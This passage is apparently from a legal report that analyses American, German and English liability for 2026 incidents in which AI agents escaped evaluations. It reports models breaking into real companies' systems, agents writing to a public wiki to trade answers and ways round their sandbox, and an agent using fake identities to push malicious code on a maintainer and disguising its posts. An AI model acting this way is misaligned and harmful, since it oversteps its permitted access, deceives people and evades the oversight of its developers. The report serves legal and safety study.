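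The $30 million is more open to challenge, since no public evidence suggests that any of these victims lost that much. But breach depends on the losses a reasonable developer would have expected beforehand, including some that, by luck, did not occur. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran the package belonged to security companies, which install suspicious software on purpose in restricted environments. If a hospital had installed it instead, the loss could have been much greater.

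A claimant would probably start with a cheaper precaution than full isolation. In the invented example, a $5,000 check of the network connection that halved the risk would prevent $300,000 of expected loss. Anthropic has acknowledged that such careful checks could have revealed the problem sooner. Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, and a court should count lost realism as part of the burden. That argument helps little here, because Anthropic and OpenAI both understood that their models would have no internet access.

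Anthropic has also supplied evidence against itself by conceding, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". It now asks outside testers to verify isolation before every evaluation, state which systems are off limits, confirm that the task is solvable and monitor runs as they happen. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally forbids claimants from using later safety measures like these to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. The concession about past practice may still be admissible, since many courts distinguish a company's account of what went wrong from the repairs it made.

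Rule 407 would not help another developer that had an accident after Anthropic published these practices. A claimant could use them to show what a careful company does. The developer might reply that most of its competitors had not adopted them either, but Hand rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs without working radios had lost their barges in a storm, and he held the tugs' owner liable even though few tugs carried radios at the time.

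### Cause and foreseeability

A claimant must show that the harm would probably not have happened without the breach. This is easy to show if the alleged breach is leaving the connection open, because Anthropic itself believes that isolation would have prevented the incidents. It is harder to show if the alleged breach is failing to specify in the prompts which systems were off limits.

Anthropic's researchers returned to particular moments in the transcripts, changed what the model saw and let it continue. Opus 4.7 interacted with the real company's site in about 69% of unmodified replays, but in none of the replays with a note saying that access was prohibited. A reminder about scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step, compared with 40% when it came three steps earlier.

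A defendant would emphasise the 40% figure, because it falls below the balance of probabilities and because instructions at the start of a long run may come hundreds of steps before the harmful act. The claimant could answer that the replays began when the model was already close to causing harm, and that a clear instruction at the outset might have kept it from getting there. Neither side could be confident, because a simulated replay may not match what would have happened in the original run. A complaint about monitoring would be easier to prove, because Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch this behaviour.

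For harm to be foreseeable, the defendant need only have expected that kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. Courts ask what a reasonable person would have known at the time, and each disclosure added to that knowledge.

| Disclosure | What the next developer should foresee |
|---|---|
| ROME, December 2025 | An agent may try to reach outside systems although nobody told it to |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 21 July 2026 | An agent in a hacking test may attack a real company, even from an environment that seems closed |
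| Anthropic, 30 July 2026 | An evaluator's environment may be open by mistake, and the victims may not notice an attack |
| OpenAI's test with Irregular, 4 August 2026 | A fault at one evaluator may affect several of its clients |
| Anthropic's later findings, August and September 2026 | An agent may continue after seeing evidence that its target is real, especially if it cannot complete its task |

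The intrusions by Anthropic's models happened in January 2026 and from April onwards, before all but the first of these disclosures. Anthropic could argue that it knew of no earlier test in which a model had attacked an outside company. A claimant would reply that Anthropic's published reports on earlier models had already described milder forms of the same reckless behavior. Anthropic was also testing how well its models could hack, with their safeguards off, so a break-in was the obvious danger if the network was open.

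No one else can now make that argument about timing. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a note by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, observes that disclosures by two laboratories do not establish an industry pattern, but concludes that the risk is "no longer hypothetical". According to The Decoder, METR had also documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

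A defendant might instead blame something that happened between its mistake and the loss. An intervening act can end the defendant's responsibility if it was extraordinary enough, and lawyers then call it a superseding cause. The model's attack is unlikely to qualify, because the reason for isolating a hacking test is to prevent such attacks.

Even a person's reckless choice does not always break the chain of causation. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station had offered a prize to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The Supreme Court of California upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had made dangerous driving foreseeable. Like that contest, Anthropic's exercise set a goal without saying how far a participant could go to reach it.

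### When the loss is only financial

The economic loss rule is the American name for the bar on recovering pure economic loss. The American Law Institute's 2020 restatement on economic harm starts from the position that people have no general duty to avoid carelessly causing purely financial loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses lost income when thousands of residents left their homes after a leak at a gas storage facility. The Supreme Court of California rejected the businesses' negligence claims because they had suffered no injury or property damage. The court worried that liability would have no clear limit.

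A company whose own servers an agent has entered can distinguish itself from those businesses. It suffered the intrusion directly, the number of companies in that position is limited, and it had no contract with the developer in which to negotiate protection. These are good arguments for an exception, though courts have ruled inconsistently in cases about stolen data.

In the *TJX* litigation (2009), a federal appeals court rejected a negligence claim by banks affected when criminals stole card data from a retailer. The banks argued that the theft had destroyed the data's value, but the court required physical destruction of property. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), by contrast, Pennsylvania's highest court let employees sue a hospital group over the theft of personal data it had required them to provide. The court held that the employer owed them a duty to protect the data. Third parties harmed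 by an agent under training have no such relationship with its developer.

The company that Opus 4.7 attacked has the best chance of avoiding the rule, because the model altered the company's records and deleted an account. American courts disagree about whether damage to data counts as damage to property, and many of the decisions concern the wording of insurance policies. The security company would have a harder time avoiding the rule if its only losses were the cost of an investigation and new credentials. The person whose information the model read in January would have to show concrete harm to sue in federal court, and they might not have suffered any.

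The economic loss rule also allows a judge to dismiss a claim early, before the claimant has seen any of the defendant's internal documents, because the law does not compensate that type of loss. Early dismissal matters more than usual here because, as Lowenstein Sandler points out, the main record of what happened may belong to the party that caused it.

### Dividing the loss between developer and evaluator

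A company that hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence. Irregular was probably an independent contractor, since it sells its services to competing developers and built its own test environments. Anthropic would therefore not automatically be liable for a mistake Irregular made alone.

A client may still be liable if it chose an incompetent contractor, if it kept control over the relevant part of the work and used that control carelessly, or if the work is unusually dangerous without special precautions. Courts developed this last exception for jobs such as excavation and demolition. It might reasonably apply to a hacking test on a model without safeguards, but it traditionally covers physical harm, so the problem of financial loss would come up again.

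A claimant may not need any exception, because Anthropic made its own decisions. It supplied models without safeguards, wrote prompts that set no limits on where to look, and left most transcripts unread until July. In the January run, a fault in Anthropic's software prevented the model from giving up. A jury could find Anthropic negligent on these facts and divide fault by percentage among Anthropic, Irregular and the victim.

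Suppose a company suffers a $1 million financial loss of a kind the law allows it to recover, and a jury puts 50% of the fault on the evaluator, 30% on the developer and 20% on the victim. The victim can recover $800,000. Because California applies joint and several liability to economic damages, the victim could collect the full $800,000 from the developer. The developer could then seek $500,000 from the evaluator through a claim called contribution or, in California, comparative indemnity.

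If the evaluator cannot pay, the developer must pay the whole $800,000, although its share of the damages by fault was only $300,000. In a state that has abolished joint liability, the developer would owe just $300,000 and the victim would go without the evaluator's $500,000. According to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026), Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million. It could probably pay a claim of this size, but it might not be able to cover several losses of $30 million.

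The contract between developer and evaluator can change all of these figures except the amount the victim may recover. In *AI liability enters the real world*, the law firm Penningtons Law expects contracts to remain the main way businesses divide such losses. If the evaluator had agreed to indemnify the developer, and the wording clearly covered the developer's own negligence, the developer could pass on the full $800,000, including its own $300,000 share. A cap of $250,000 on the evaluator's liability might leave the developer with the other $550,000.

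An evaluator also has good reason to ask its client for an indemnity. It may be much smaller than the client, and it has to handle a model whose abilities nobody yet knows. In ImmuniWeb's *Excuses like ‘AI did it’ don't exist*, a security executive warned that a company using somebody else's model for security testing would be "fully liable" if something went wrong, and might then have to sue the model's supplier. That overstates the law, since the victim would still have to prove negligence and could sue the developer directly, but it describes the evaluator's commercial risk fairly well.

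### Weak passwords and leaked credentials

Anthropic reported that its models had used basic methods, including exploiting weak passwords, and Irregular criticised one victim's security. A defendant would use both points to argue comparative fault, which reduces a claimant's compensation to reflect their own carelessness.

Hand's formula comes from a decision about a victim's fault. The barge's owner was seeking compensation, and the court held it partly responsible for the sinking because its attendant had been away without a good excuse. By the same reasoning, a company that could have replaced a weak password in five minutes will struggle to explain why it did not. Criminals look for weak passwords all the time, and a reasonable company protects itself against such criminals even if it has no reason to expect an attack by an AI developer.

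How much a victim's own carelessness reduces its recovery depends on the state. If a jury assigned the victim 55% of the fault for a $1 million loss, the victim would still recover $450,000 in California. It would recover nothing in most other states, which bar claims once the victim's share reaches half or, in some states, exceeds half. In Maryland, Virginia and a few other places, even slight carelessness by the victim can defeat the claim. Because Anthropic has not named the victims, outsiders can't tell which state's law would apply.

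A jury should distinguish among the victims. The security company's scanner ran the malicious package because the company's work includes running suspicious software. A defendant might compare the company to a firefighter, who in many states cannot sue the person who carelessly started the fire. The comparison has some force for the cost of examining the package but less for the later break-in, since agreeing to inspect dangerous software does not mean agreeing to let its author into a database. The company's failure to protect the scanner's credentials would still reduce what it could recover.

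### Testing the developer's best defence

The best argument that a developer in Anthropic's position took due care is that it reasonably relied on a specialist. Irregular's business was building these environments, and it also worked for Anthropic's main competitors. Neither company knew that the connection was open. Anthropic also found the intrusions itself and told victims who had noticed nothing. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues more broadly in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that liability after the event is "in certain respects perverse", because society depends on developers to discover the risks of their own models. A company that expects to be sued over whatever it finds may look less carefully.

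Reliance on a contractor is a strong defense against a claim about the configuration error alone. Companies hire specialists because they cannot check everything themselves, and a developer may have little view of a contractor's network. This defense is weaker against the complaint that nobody read the transcripts. In January, the early version of Opus 4.6 reached the internet by the same route the research model later used. If someone had noticed that intrusion at the time, Anthropic and Irregular could have closed the route months before the later break-in.

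Irregular would reply that finding such a run is extremely difficult, because a hacking test produces huge logs full of suspicious activity and the intrusions tend to come late. Once Anthropic looked for incidents, it found three in about a day but missed the January run. A jury could reasonably decide that Anthropic should have searched earlier and still doubt that an earlier search would have found the run that mattered most.

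The worry about discouraging disclosure is a weaker defence in court, because breach depends on the care a developer took before the harm. Honesty afterwards does not change that, though it may help persuade a victim to settle. Ramakrishnan proposes regulating developers before their models cause harm, with government bodies or neutral experts checking their work, but strangers harmed when those checks fail would still need to sue.

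## The German wiki: use of a small site's resources

DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, let anyone edit its pages, and OpenAI's agents did so thousands of times in May and June 2026. They may never have broken into anything there, whereas Anthropic's models broke into computers that their owners had tried to protect, however badly. Even so, the wiki's operator had to store the posts, work out what was happening and clean up. No claim, charge, fine or settlement over the wiki had become public by December 2026.

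### A message board on somebody else's site

DseWiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Agents first managed to post there on 24 May. In late August, researchers looking for signs of stray agents found about 17,000 posts on the wiki and roughly 1,000 more on other sites. Counts vary with the method, and TechSpot reports that the researchers' published dataset contains 14,666 edits across 4,584 pages.

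The researchers, who included Sydney Von Arx of the nonprofit Nightingale, believe the agents were doing a timed web search exercise. According to their account, quoted in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the agents were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to write anyway, and traded answers and tips for getting round OpenAI's restrictions. Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that the agents created backups when a moderator began deleting pages in June. Visitors from OpenAI's own network appeared on the site on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day.

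Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) notes that the researchers had only the posts to work from, so they had to guess a lot, including whose agents these were. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own but did not say whether it had been training or evaluating them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, calls the tasks evaluations. Congressman Greg Casar's letter to OpenAI (Casar, 2026) quotes a company footnote about "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", but the footnote does not mention the wiki. A reward for correct answers would explain why the agents traded them, but evaluations also score answers, so the trading does not show whether this was training. If it was, a claimant would want to know whether answers copied from the wiki earned a reward.

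In a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* printed in full, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it regarded it as misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, similar to cases it had already published. It had treated misalignment largely as a research question and the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident. Seetharaman and Satter's sources said officials had kept the wiki quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face, and that legal advisers were among those resisting a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one. Whatever the motive, a company that treats an event as a research question has little reason to check whether it harmed anyone.

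Seetharaman and Satter quoted researchers, academics and OpenAI, but nobody from the wiki, and no figure for the operator's losses is public. The following rough estimates use invented figures for post size, moderation time and wages. At 5 kilobytes each, the 17,000 posts would fill 85 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. Labour would cost more, since a moderator who spent one minute on each of the 4,584 pages would work for about 76 hours and earn €1,910 at €25 an hour. A tool for deleting pages in bulk would greatly reduce that time, and a volunteer would have no wages to claim. Chris (2026) reports in *KI-Agenten entdecken deutsches Wiki als Kommunikationskanal* that the operator also restricted who could write to the site, which is a real loss for an open wiki but hard to value in money.

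### Trespass to chattels

Reuters concluded that the agents' conduct on such sites was not hacking and was in some ways "closer to spam", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Agenten* (2026). American courts have a tort for spam called trespass to chattels. It is an old claim for intentionally interfering with somebody's movable property without taking it, and judges began applying it to computers in the 1990s.

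In *CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions* (1997), a marketing firm kept sending bulk email to an online service's subscribers after the service told it to stop. A federal court in Ohio granted an injunction. The messages used up disk space and processing power, which made the equipment less valuable to CompuServe even though nothing was broken.

*eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000) went further. Bidder's Edge collected auction listings from several sites and sent eBay about 100,000 automated requests a day, which was at most about 1.5% of eBay's traffic and too little to slow the site down. A federal court in California still ordered the company to stop, because others might do the same if the court allowed it, and their combined traffic could overload eBay's servers.

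The Supreme Court of California then narrowed the tort in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former Intel employee had sent six emails criticizing the company to thousands of its staff. The court rejected Intel's claim by four votes to three because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor impaired how they worked. The court did not count the time staff spent reading the emails, or the time Intel spent trying to block them, as an injury to the computers. Counting the time spent on blocking would have been circular, because it would have treated the effort to prevent a harm as the harm itself.

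DseWiki's operator would probably lose under *Hamidi*. About 17,000 posts in 30 days is one every two and a half minutes, which even an old server can handle, though the agents' reading would have added to the load. The moderator's 76 hours resemble the time Intel's staff spent on the messages. The operator could reply that Intel was trying to keep messages out, whereas the moderator was removing thousands of pages already on the machine, and that a wiki full of agents' notes is a worse wiki even if the server runs normally. This is a good reply, but it treats the wiki's contents as part of the chattel, and *Hamidi* was about how well the computers worked.

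Intent is less of an obstacle here than it was for Hugging Face. The tort requires an intention to use or touch the property, not to harm it, and mistakenly believing one has permission is generally no excuse. OpenAI had deliberately let these agents contact websites. It could still argue that it meant the agents only to read the sites, and that nobody intended the posts.

Larger sites may find it easier to prove impairment. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported on 5 October that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests (Januschewsky, 2026, *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*). WinFuture's *KI-Agenten außer Kontrolle* (2026) also reports a massive increase in traffic. If the traffic slowed the service for readers, Wikimedia would satisfy *Hamidi*. Otherwise, it could use eBay's argument about copycats,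 which is more persuasive now that many companies train agents on the open web. California courts would be wary of that argument, since *Hamidi* allows an injunction only against harm that is actually threatened.

### What an open site permits

OpenAI's most natural defence is that an open wiki invites strangers to edit it. Permission also matters under computer misuse law. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit thought that automated copying from public web pages probably did not breach the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but said that a claim for trespass to chattels might still be available.

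An invitation can be limited by its purpose, as when a library lets anyone come in to read but not to run a business. DseWiki invited notes on software development, and a reasonable visitor would understand that it did not invite thousands of messages about how to beat another company's tests. The owner can also withdraw permission. When the moderator began deleting the agents' pages, a human contributor would have understood that the posts were unwelcome, so a claim over later posts is stronger than one over the first posts in May.

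Permission to edit also does not cover attacking the site's software or posing as its owner. The researchers found attempts at both. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that the tampering amounted to attempted hacking, but OpenAI disputed that. If the attempts failed, they caused no damage that a tort claim could compensate, but they would still weaken the argument that the agents behaved like ordinary contributors.

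A site could forbid automated posting in its terms of use, but the terms help only if they bind the company running the agent. American courts ask mainly whether the user had notice. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a federal appeals court held a company to terms that appeared after each of its many automated queries, because the company admitted knowing about them. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to bind a shopper to terms behind a link at the foot of the page.

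An agent complicates this because the developer's employees may never see the page. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract for its user even if no person reviewed what it did. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, similarly treated a computer's declaration as that of the company using it in a 2012 case about an automated flight booking. An agent that ticks a box marked "I agree" therefore probably binds its developer, while one that posts without encountering any terms probably does not. A site owner can improve its position by sending its rules to the developer, which would then know them whatever its agents had read. Even so, damages for breach of contract normally depend on the loss, and DseWiki's is small.

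### German criminal law

Most coverage calls the wiki German, but KIberblick's *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (2026) places it in Graz, Austria. For torts that cross borders, EU rules normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, so Austrian law would probably apply if the damage was to the server. German law would govern the same conduct on a site hosted in Germany, and arguably DseWiki's claim if the operator suffered its loss in Germany.

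Three offences in Germany's Criminal Code might apply. Section 202a covers people who get past a security barrier to reach data that is not meant for them, but an open wiki has no such barrier. Section 303a covers unlawfully deleting, suppressing, disabling or altering data. Adding a new page alters very little, but overwriting somebody else's page could qualify. Section 303b, on computer sabotage, requires serious disruption to data processing that is of substantial importance to someone. That would be hard to show for a site with two edits a year, but easier for Wikimedia.

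All three offences require intention, which German law defines more broadly than American law does. It includes conditional intent, in which a person sees that a result is possible and accepts it. Engineers who learned in June that their agents were overwriting a stranger's pages and let the run continue might have had conditional intent. But the editing stopped within a day of the visits from OpenAI's network, which suggests that whoever noticed it acted quickly. If somebody had ignored an earlier warning, that would make conditional intent more likely. Prosecutors would also have to find an individual to charge, because companies cannot be convicted under German criminal law, although separate rules allow fines against them.

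Small victims may also miss the deadline for a criminal complaint. Prosecutors pursue offences under sections 303a and 303b only if the victim files a complaint or they see a special public interest. The victim has three months to file after learning of the act and the offender's identity. If that period began with OpenAI's confirmation of 5 September, it ended in early December 2026. A victim could argue that it did not begin then, because knowing the company's name is not the same as knowing which person committed the offence.

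### Compensation and injunctions under the Civil Code

Section 823 of the German Civil Code is the main basis for tort claims. It requires compensation from anyone who unlawfully injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or a similar right, whether intentionally or negligently. Purely financial loss falls outside this list. Some German courts have treated deleting stored data as damage to the disk that holds it, which would support a claim by a site whose pages an agent had erased. Adding text to a disk with free space is harder to describe as damage.

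Losing the use of property can count as injury to property if the loss is severe, even when the property itself is unharmed. In a 1970 case, the Federal Court of Justice held that a ship's owner had suffered such an injury when a collapsed canal wall trapped the ship for months. DseWiki stayed online and usable throughout, so any loss of use was well short of that severity.

A business would have a stronger claim. In 2009 the same court held that even one unsolicited advertising email can unlawfully interfere with a business, partly because somebody has to spend time sorting it out. The California court refused to count such time in *Hamidi*. A company whose support forum had filled up with agents' messages could therefore make a credible claim in Germany that would probably fail in California. The messages were not advertising, and a forum invites posts in a way that an inbox does not invite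 marketing, but neither difference reduces the time a moderator has to spend on them. A hobby site cannot use this rule because it is not a business.

Section 823 also allows a claim when the defendant breaches a law meant to protect people like the claimant. The data offences are such laws. A claim based on them covers purely financial loss, but it again requires proof of intention.

Under Section 831, anyone who uses another person to carry out a task is liable for harm that person unlawfully causes in doing it, even if that person was not at fault. They can avoid liability by proving that they chose and supervised the person with reasonable care, or that such care would not have prevented the harm. If the section applied to software, OpenAI would bear the burden of proving that it had supervised its agents properly. That would not be easy, because its agents left about 17,000 posts on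 the wiki and kept posting after the moderator had begun deleting their pages.

But the section refers to "another", which means a person, and courts have not extended it to software. Legal scholars have proposed extending it by analogy, arguing that a company should not escape the burden of proof by replacing an employee with a machine. The counterargument is that the rule depends on choosing and supervising somebody with a will of their own, and that section 823 already makes careless developers liable. An analogy would also shift the burden of proof across a whole industry, a change many judges would leave to parliament. Austria's rule makes a person liable for using an unfit helper, or for knowingly using a dangerous one, but it too was written for human helpers.

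A small site's best remedy may be section 1004, which does not require fault. It lets owners require whoever is responsible for an interference with their property to remove it, and obtain an injunction if it is likely to happen again. After one unlawful interference, German courts usually presume that another will follow until the defendant signs a promise not to repeat it, backed by a penalty. In 2003 the Federal Court of Justice let a landowner recover the cost of digging out a neighbour's invading tree roots, because the work had saved the neighbour from having to do it. By the same reasoning, the wiki might recover its clean-up costs without proving that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI would reply that the site had consented to posts, but this argument is weak for anything posted after the deletions began. It would also argue that 85 megabytes of text do not interfere with anybody's property,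 and this could defeat the claim.

### Collecting small losses

A €1,910 claim is rarely worth a lawsuit. American litigants usually pay their own lawyers even if they win. In Germany the loser pays the winner's costs, with lawyers' fees capped at statutory rates, so an operator who sues and loses has to pay OpenAI's costs on that basis. A German claimant who learned the facts in 2026 generally has until the end of 2029 to sue.

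Other victims lost even less. In *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, Nolan (2026) describes a high school teacher's chemistry wiki with close to 30 stray edits and a news page at Vanderbilt University that agents requested tens of thousands of times. The agents also used other people's access keys to query an FBI crime statistics site, and left one user's key in a public log, perhaps without the owner knowing. Many victims also cannot identify a defendant. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by 10 September but could not link most of the new ones to any company.

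Combining the claims is difficult. An American class action requires enough claimants that joining them one by one would be impractical, and courts often look for about 40. A 2023 German law lets consumer associations seek compensation for groups that can include very small businesses, but the association must show that the case may affect at least 50 claimants with largely similar claims. KIberblick counted just over 20 further websites, in several countries and with quite different complaints. A teacher who deleted 30 edits and a university whose statistics page was overloaded would not obviously belong in the same class.

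Regulators can act even when no victim has lost much money, though a fine would not reimburse the moderator. In August, state attorneys general warned OpenAI that it may have broken consumer-protection law, according to the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). Their letter concerned the intrusion, not the wiki, and New Jersey's case against E-Sports suggests that such laws work best when the victims are the company's own customers. In Europe, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, as Nolan notes. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, observes that the deadlines in the accompanying code of practice cover security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full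 of agents' posts fits neither category well.

Disclosure would help more, because victims cannot claim for an event they do not know about. On 16 September, OpenAI published its promised framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports. The framework sets out which examples the company will report and what each report will include. It is voluntary, and a particular site owner may not learn from a general report that their server was involved. In a letter to OpenAI, the American senator Richard Blumenthal had requested a list of every website its agents had used to coordinate, which would be more useful to claimants (Blumenthal, 2026).

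With such a list, OpenAI could pay the sites without waiting to be sued. Offering €1,910 to each of 25 sites would total €47,750, probably less than the cost of defending one contested lawsuit. German companies often make such payments expressly without accepting a legal duty, so the offer need not be an admission. OpenAI might worry about false claims from sites that suffered ordinary spam, but it could check most claims against its own records of which addresses the agents contacted. A volunteer moderator who has only a deleted page and an Azure address is far less able to establish what happened.

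## The UK AI Security Institute's test: English law

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within a British government department, tests companies' models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026, an Anthropic model it was testing tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Because AISI is part of the government, a maintainer who wanted to sue would start with the Crown, as English law calls the British state. The maintainer could also consider suing the company that supplied the model.

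The incident happened during an evaluation. No claim, charge, fine or settlement over it had become public by December 2026.

### What the agents did

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

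Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic in their own tests, AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the models' hacking filters. Both were standard practice in its cyber testing at the time.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of an open-source project, submitted a malicious change to the project's code, and used several fake accounts to argue for it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A maintainer rejected the change. The agent also sent harmful files to real people, one of whom suspected they were harmful and opened the code in an isolated environment. It left messages on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, inviting other agents to use its accounts, and some did.

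AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. They later worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to warn the users the agents had contacted. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

### Knowledge under the Computer Misuse Act

The *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, passed by the UK Parliament, contains four offences that might apply.

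| Section | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Causing a computer to perform a function | Intent to secure access, and knowledge that the access is unauthorised | 2 years |
| 3 | Doing an unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, and intent or recklessness about impairing a computer, program or data | 10 years |
| 3ZA | Doing such an act and causing or seriously risking grave damage, for example to health services or the economy | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, and intent or recklessness about the damage | 14 years, or life in the worst cases |
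| 3A | Supplying a tool for these offences | Intent that someone will use it for one, or belief that someone is likely to | 2 years |

AISI's researchers plainly caused computers to perform functions, and they wanted the agents to gain access to data. But the access a person intends must be unauthorised, and the researchers intended the agents to break into AISI's own practice network, which AISI was entitled to allow. A prosecutor might argue that the researchers wanted a break-in and that it does not matter where it happened, because under section 1 the intent need not concern any particular computer. But that provision is meant for a hacker who does not care whose machine he enters.

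Section 3 is more promising for a prosecutor because it defines doing an act to include "causing an act to be done". Under that wording, a court would not have to decide whether the agent or its operator contacted GitHub, which was the difficulty in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. English courts have sometimes read "causing" broadly. In *Environment Agency v Empress Car* (1998), a stranger opened the unlocked tap on a company's diesel tank. The House of Lords held that the company had caused the resulting pollution, because such vandalism is an ordinary fact of life. The Lords later treated the case as one about pollution law, and said in *R v Kennedy* (2007) that a person's free and informed choice normally breaks the chain of causation. An AI agent is not a person, so AISI could not easily rely on that rule.

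A defendant probably could not rely on the fact that GitHub invites the public to propose changes to code. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent millions of emails to a former employer, and the High Court held that a company's general willingness to receive email did not extend to messages sent to disrupt its system. Similarly, a project that welcomes contributions has not agreed to receive malicious ones. The maintainer's refusal of the code would not matter either, since section 3 does not require actual impairment.

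The prosecution would still have to prove knowledge. Section 3 applies recklessness only to the effects of an act, such as damage to a program. It separately requires the person to know, when doing the act, that the act is unauthorised. A researcher who believes there is a one in ten chance that an agent will attack a stranger's server and damage it, and starts the run anyway without a good reason, is reckless about the damage under the test in *R v G* (2003). But the researcher does not know that an unauthorised act is taking place, because they saw only a one in ten chance of one.

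The Act's test is what the person knew about the particular act they did or caused. A prosecutor might point out that the researcher knew any attack on an outside server would be unauthorised, but that is knowledge about a type of act. HSF Kramer, an international law firm, reached a similar view in a note on the Hugging Face intrusion, saying the recklessness test would not seem to apply to a human who was unaware that an act against someone else's computer would take place. No court has ruled on the point.

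A researcher who found out and did nothing would be more likely to face a criminal charge. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had started the fire, become aware of it, and not taken the steps open to him to deal with it. A researcher who saw the fake accounts and let the agent carry on would be in a similar position. AISI's staff shut everything down, which makes such a charge very unlikely.

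*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up paper of October, examined what the agent appeared to understand. During the attack, Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas". In later simulations, it often justified this label with poor reasoning. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. When the researchers asked it directly, it often answered that an attack would harm a real person, yet it went on attacking in the same circumstances. Six of the seven models they compared in this way showed the same gap between answers and behaviour.

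English law, like American law, has no rule that attributes an AI system's apparent knowledge to the people running it. But these answers may matter in future cases, because a researcher who has read the paper can no longer assume that a model that can describe its targets correctly will act accordingly.

Section 3A probably does not cover Anthropic's supply of the model without its usual filters. Anthropic would have had to intend someone to use the model to commit an offence, or believe that someone was likely to. It gave the model to a government body for testing, and if nobody at AISI had the knowledge that sections 1 and 3 require, there was no offence for Anthropic to anticipate.

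The defendants would also have to be individuals, because the Computer Misuse Act has no provision binding the Crown. A statute binds the Crown only if it says so or clearly implies it, and in *R (Black) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017) the Supreme Court held on that basis that the workplace smoking ban did not apply to state prisons. Researchers have no such protection, and the Act covers anyone who acts from Britain, even if the computer they interfere with is abroad.

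### Breaking GitHub's terms

GitHub confirmed to AISI that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service. Breach of contract does not require guilty knowledge, so it is the easiest wrong in this incident to prove. It is harder to identify who contracted with GitHub, because the agent opened accounts under invented names and no human at AISI appears to have accepted the terms for those accounts. An English court would probably still hold AISI to the terms, since AISI ran the software that signed up.

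GitHub's standard terms have long forbidden accounts created by automated methods. They also require users to cover certain claims against the company, and they are governed by Californian law, so a Californian court would probably decide any dispute. GitHub's own loss was limited to staff time, and closing accounts is a much cheaper way to punish a breach than suing. For a body that needs access to public code, losing its accounts could matter more than paying damages.

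The maintainer was not a party to AISI's agreement with GitHub, so its terms offer the maintainer little help. The maintainer would have to sue in tort.

### A legal statement on AI harms

English judges have had very few chances to apply tort law to AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, tried to fill this gap in July 2026 with a legal statement of about 130 pages, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement covers harm that nobody set out to cause. The incident falls within that subject because no human at AISI is known to have intended the lie to a maintainer, even though the lie looks deliberate.

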